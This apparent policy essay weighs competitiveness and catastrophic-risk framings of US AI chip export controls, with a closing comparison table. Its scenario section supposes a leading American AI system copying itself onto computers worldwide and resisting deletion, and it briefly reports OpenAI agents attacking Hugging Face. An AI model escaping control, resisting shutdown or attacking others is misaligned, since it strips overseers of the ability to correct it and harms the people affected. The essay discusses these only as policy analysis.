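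None of these answers depends much on what the Gulf company plans to build, but someone who fears catastrophe would care about that most. If an American cloud company owned the chips and rented them out in small amounts, the sale might not create another developer capable of building the most dangerous systems. If the buyer planned to train such systems itself, one more company could lose control of them, and American safety laws would not bind its government. The United States would have the most influence before delivery, when it could require the buyer to accept inspections and report large training runs.

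American officials have mostly treated such exports as a question of diversion and market share. According to The Legal 500's *'AI Diffusion' 2.0* (2026), advanced chips already needed a licence for about 40 countries, including Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates, before November 2026. When the Bureau of Industry and Security announced the November rule, it said it wanted the world to adopt American technology for legitimate purposes without endangering US national security. Under the rule, the Gulf company would trigger the new licence requirement if it provided a Chinese customer with the computing power of more than about 750 H100s. But it could use all 200,000 of its own chips for a single training run unless its licence prohibited this.

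Esposito and Sergi report that the administration also circulated a draft rule in February 2026 that would have further limited chip sales worldwide, then withdrew it within weeks. A former official thought the administration was divided over how to achieve dominance in AI, which is a disagreement within the competitiveness framing.

In Congress, the AI OVERWATCH Act would make it easier for American cloud companies to export chips to the Gulf if they kept ownership and control of the chips and met security standards. These conditions would reduce the danger of misuse as well as diversion by making it harder for a host government or a thief to take over the data centre. Sanders's bill would stop the exports until the Gulf states passed comparable laws.

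### If China accepted verified safety limits

Suppose China agreed to cap its largest training runs and let inspectors into its data centres, and the inspectors confirmed that it was complying with the cap.

Hawks would have good reasons to keep the controls. The Chinese army could still use the chips for intelligence and cyber operations. A cap that bound both countries might even make the number of chips matter more, because neither side could make up for a shortage by building a much better model.

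People who fear catastrophe would have much less reason to keep the ban, and legal sales would help inspectors to count China's chips. But lifting the controls all at once would be unwise. If China bought five million chips in the first year and then expelled the inspectors, the United States could not take the chips back. Selling a limited number each year to registered data centres would be safer, because China would lose future deliveries if it broke the agreement. The controls would also have to continue for countries that had not joined.

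Under Sanders's bill, China could escape the export ban by passing comparable laws. Those laws would have to cover workers' incomes, electricity prices and the environment as well as safety, but the bill does not require inspectors to confirm that China obeys them. The bill also would not repeal the existing licence rules for China, so the Commerce Department could still refuse a sale.

If China can expect to buy Blackwells in two or three years because they will be old by then, as Trump's remark suggests, it has less reason to accept inspections in return for the chips. Others have rejected trading the controls. Finer urged Congress not to bargain them away in trade talks, and Amodei wants them to stay in place during safety talks.

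The two governments have so far agreed only to improve communication about AI risks, which is far short of exchanging chips for verified limits. The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* reports that Trump and Xi had a friendly meeting on 19 November, the day the remote access rule took effect. This suggests that tighter controls need not end contact between the leaders.

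### If the leading American developer lost control

If the world's most capable AI system belonged to an American company, keeping chips from China would not prevent the system from copying itself onto computers around the world and resisting attempts to delete it.

Both framings would support stopping the system, because it could attack American military networks as easily as hospitals, but they would call for different next steps. If the government mainly feared that China would overtake the United States, it might shut down that one system, tighten the export controls and let other American developers continue. If it mainly feared another loss of control, it would also stop other companies from using similar methods until researchers understood what had gone wrong. It would warn Beijing too, because Chinese developers might be about to make the same mistake.

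Legislators have begun to prepare for such an event, but mostly by planning how to investigate it. Lau and colleagues report that the new AI Safety and Innovation Caucus in the House would use its members' contacts in industry, government and the intelligence agencies to find the cause of an AI failure and advise Congress. The caucus would have no power to shut down a system. Sanders's bill would stop new data centres from opening but let existing ones keep running. It also calls for a review before a product's release, which is too late if a system escapes while its developer is still testing it.

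A milder case occurred in the summer of 2026, when agents belonging to OpenAI, an American company, attacked another AI company, Hugging Face. BIS's largest new chip control since then came in November and dealt with Chinese companies that rent computing power. Export law may not be able to do more than that, but even a strict export policy would help little in this case.

### Two uses for a chip's location

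Both framings seem to support tracking exported chips. Eastland reports that Warren, who supports the Chip Security Act, wants every chip that leaves the country tagged "so we can tell what country it goes to". The same technology could help governments check compliance with an agreement on AI, but it would have to do more than identify a chip's destination.

One proposed way to check a chip's location is to time its reply to a message. A trusted server sends the chip a coded message that only that chip can answer correctly. Signals cannot travel faster than light, so if the reply arrives within 10 milliseconds, the chip is less than 1,500 kilometres from the server. If the server were in Singapore, a reply that fast would show that the chip was not in mainland China.

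That would be enough for an export official trying to catch smugglers. Inspectors checking an agreement would also need to know which data centre held the chip and whether it was being used for a forbidden training run. They would need the same information about chips in the United States, which the Chip Security Act does not cover.

They would also need a system that both governments trusted. Nvidia's tracking software is meant to support audits by the US government, and Beijing has questioned the company about alleged back doors in its chips. China would be unlikely to accept an agreement if only an American company could read and alter the evidence. A tracking system that both countries could inspect would be more useful for a treaty, though it might also help smugglers find its weaknesses.

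Supporters of both framings can still vote for tracking now. It would give companies practice in recording where their chips are, which a later agreement could build on. But if Chinese officials come to see tracking as an American spying tool, the smuggling law could make that agreement harder to reach.

### Whether the framings are complements

One could object that this exaggerates the conflict because the two framings complement each other. On this view, a lead gives the United States time to make AI safe, and safer AI is more useful to its army and companies. A country that controls most of the world's chips is also better placed to set rules for using them.

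The objection is right about much of current policy. A China hawk and someone who fears misuse can both want to stop smuggling, protect model weights from theft and keep the newest chips out of China as long as Chinese developers take fewer precautions. The US lead over China would also be valuable if an American developer lost control of an AI system, because the United States could shut down its leading developers for a while without falling behind.

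The claim that the two framings support the same rules is less convincing when a policy involves a trade-off. The United States cannot use the same months both to slow down for safety and to extend its lead. It also cannot offer China Blackwell chips in return for inspections while promising never to sell them. In the Gulf, the two framings support the same rules if an American company runs the data centre securely, but different rules if the buyer wants to build its own frontier models.

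The catastrophic risk and competitiveness framings complement each other best when the controls don't burden American developers and China has offered no concessions in return. Congress has taken most of its votes on chips so far under these conditions, which may be why members have rarely had to choose between the two framings.

| Choice | Competitiveness framing | Catastrophic-risk framing | Closest rule, bill or statement |
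|---|---|---|---|
| Newest chips for China | Refuse, for those who put military strength first; sell, for some who put market share first | Usually refuse, unless sales help to secure or verify an agreement | AI OVERWATCH would ban Blackwell-class sales for at least 18 months |
| Countries covered | China, other adversaries and places from which chips may reach them | Any country where someone could build a dangerous system | BIS's November 2026 rule for the first; Sanders's bill for the second |
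| Level of the limit | Moves with the gap between the countries | Stays at a dangerous level of capability, so the compute limit falls as algorithms improve | The January 2026 cap on H200s moves with American sales |
| Trading controls | Some accept money or trade concessions; hawks refuse | Money does not help; verified safety limits might | 25% tariff on H200s bound for China |
| American developers | Help them stay ahead | Limit them too | Sanders's bill would halt new AI data centres |
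| Purpose of a lead | Keep it, or use it to build lasting advantages | Use it to slow down and make AI safe | Amodei's pacing plan takes the second view |
| End of the controls | When the chip is old or China can match it | When developers can control their systems or a verified agreement is in place | Trump suggests Blackwell sales in two or three years |
| Large Gulf exports | Sell if the chips will not serve China | Sell only with oversight of who trains what | AI OVERWATCH would ease exports by trusted American cloud companies |
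| China accepts verified limits | Keep most controls for military reasons | Relax them in stages | The two governments have agreed only to better communication about AI risks |
| American developer loses control | Stop the system and keep China from catching up | Stop similar projects everywhere and warn other governments | The House caucus would investigate and advise |
| Location verification | Catch smugglers | Catch smugglers and prepare for inspections of both countries | The Chip Security Act covers only exported chips |
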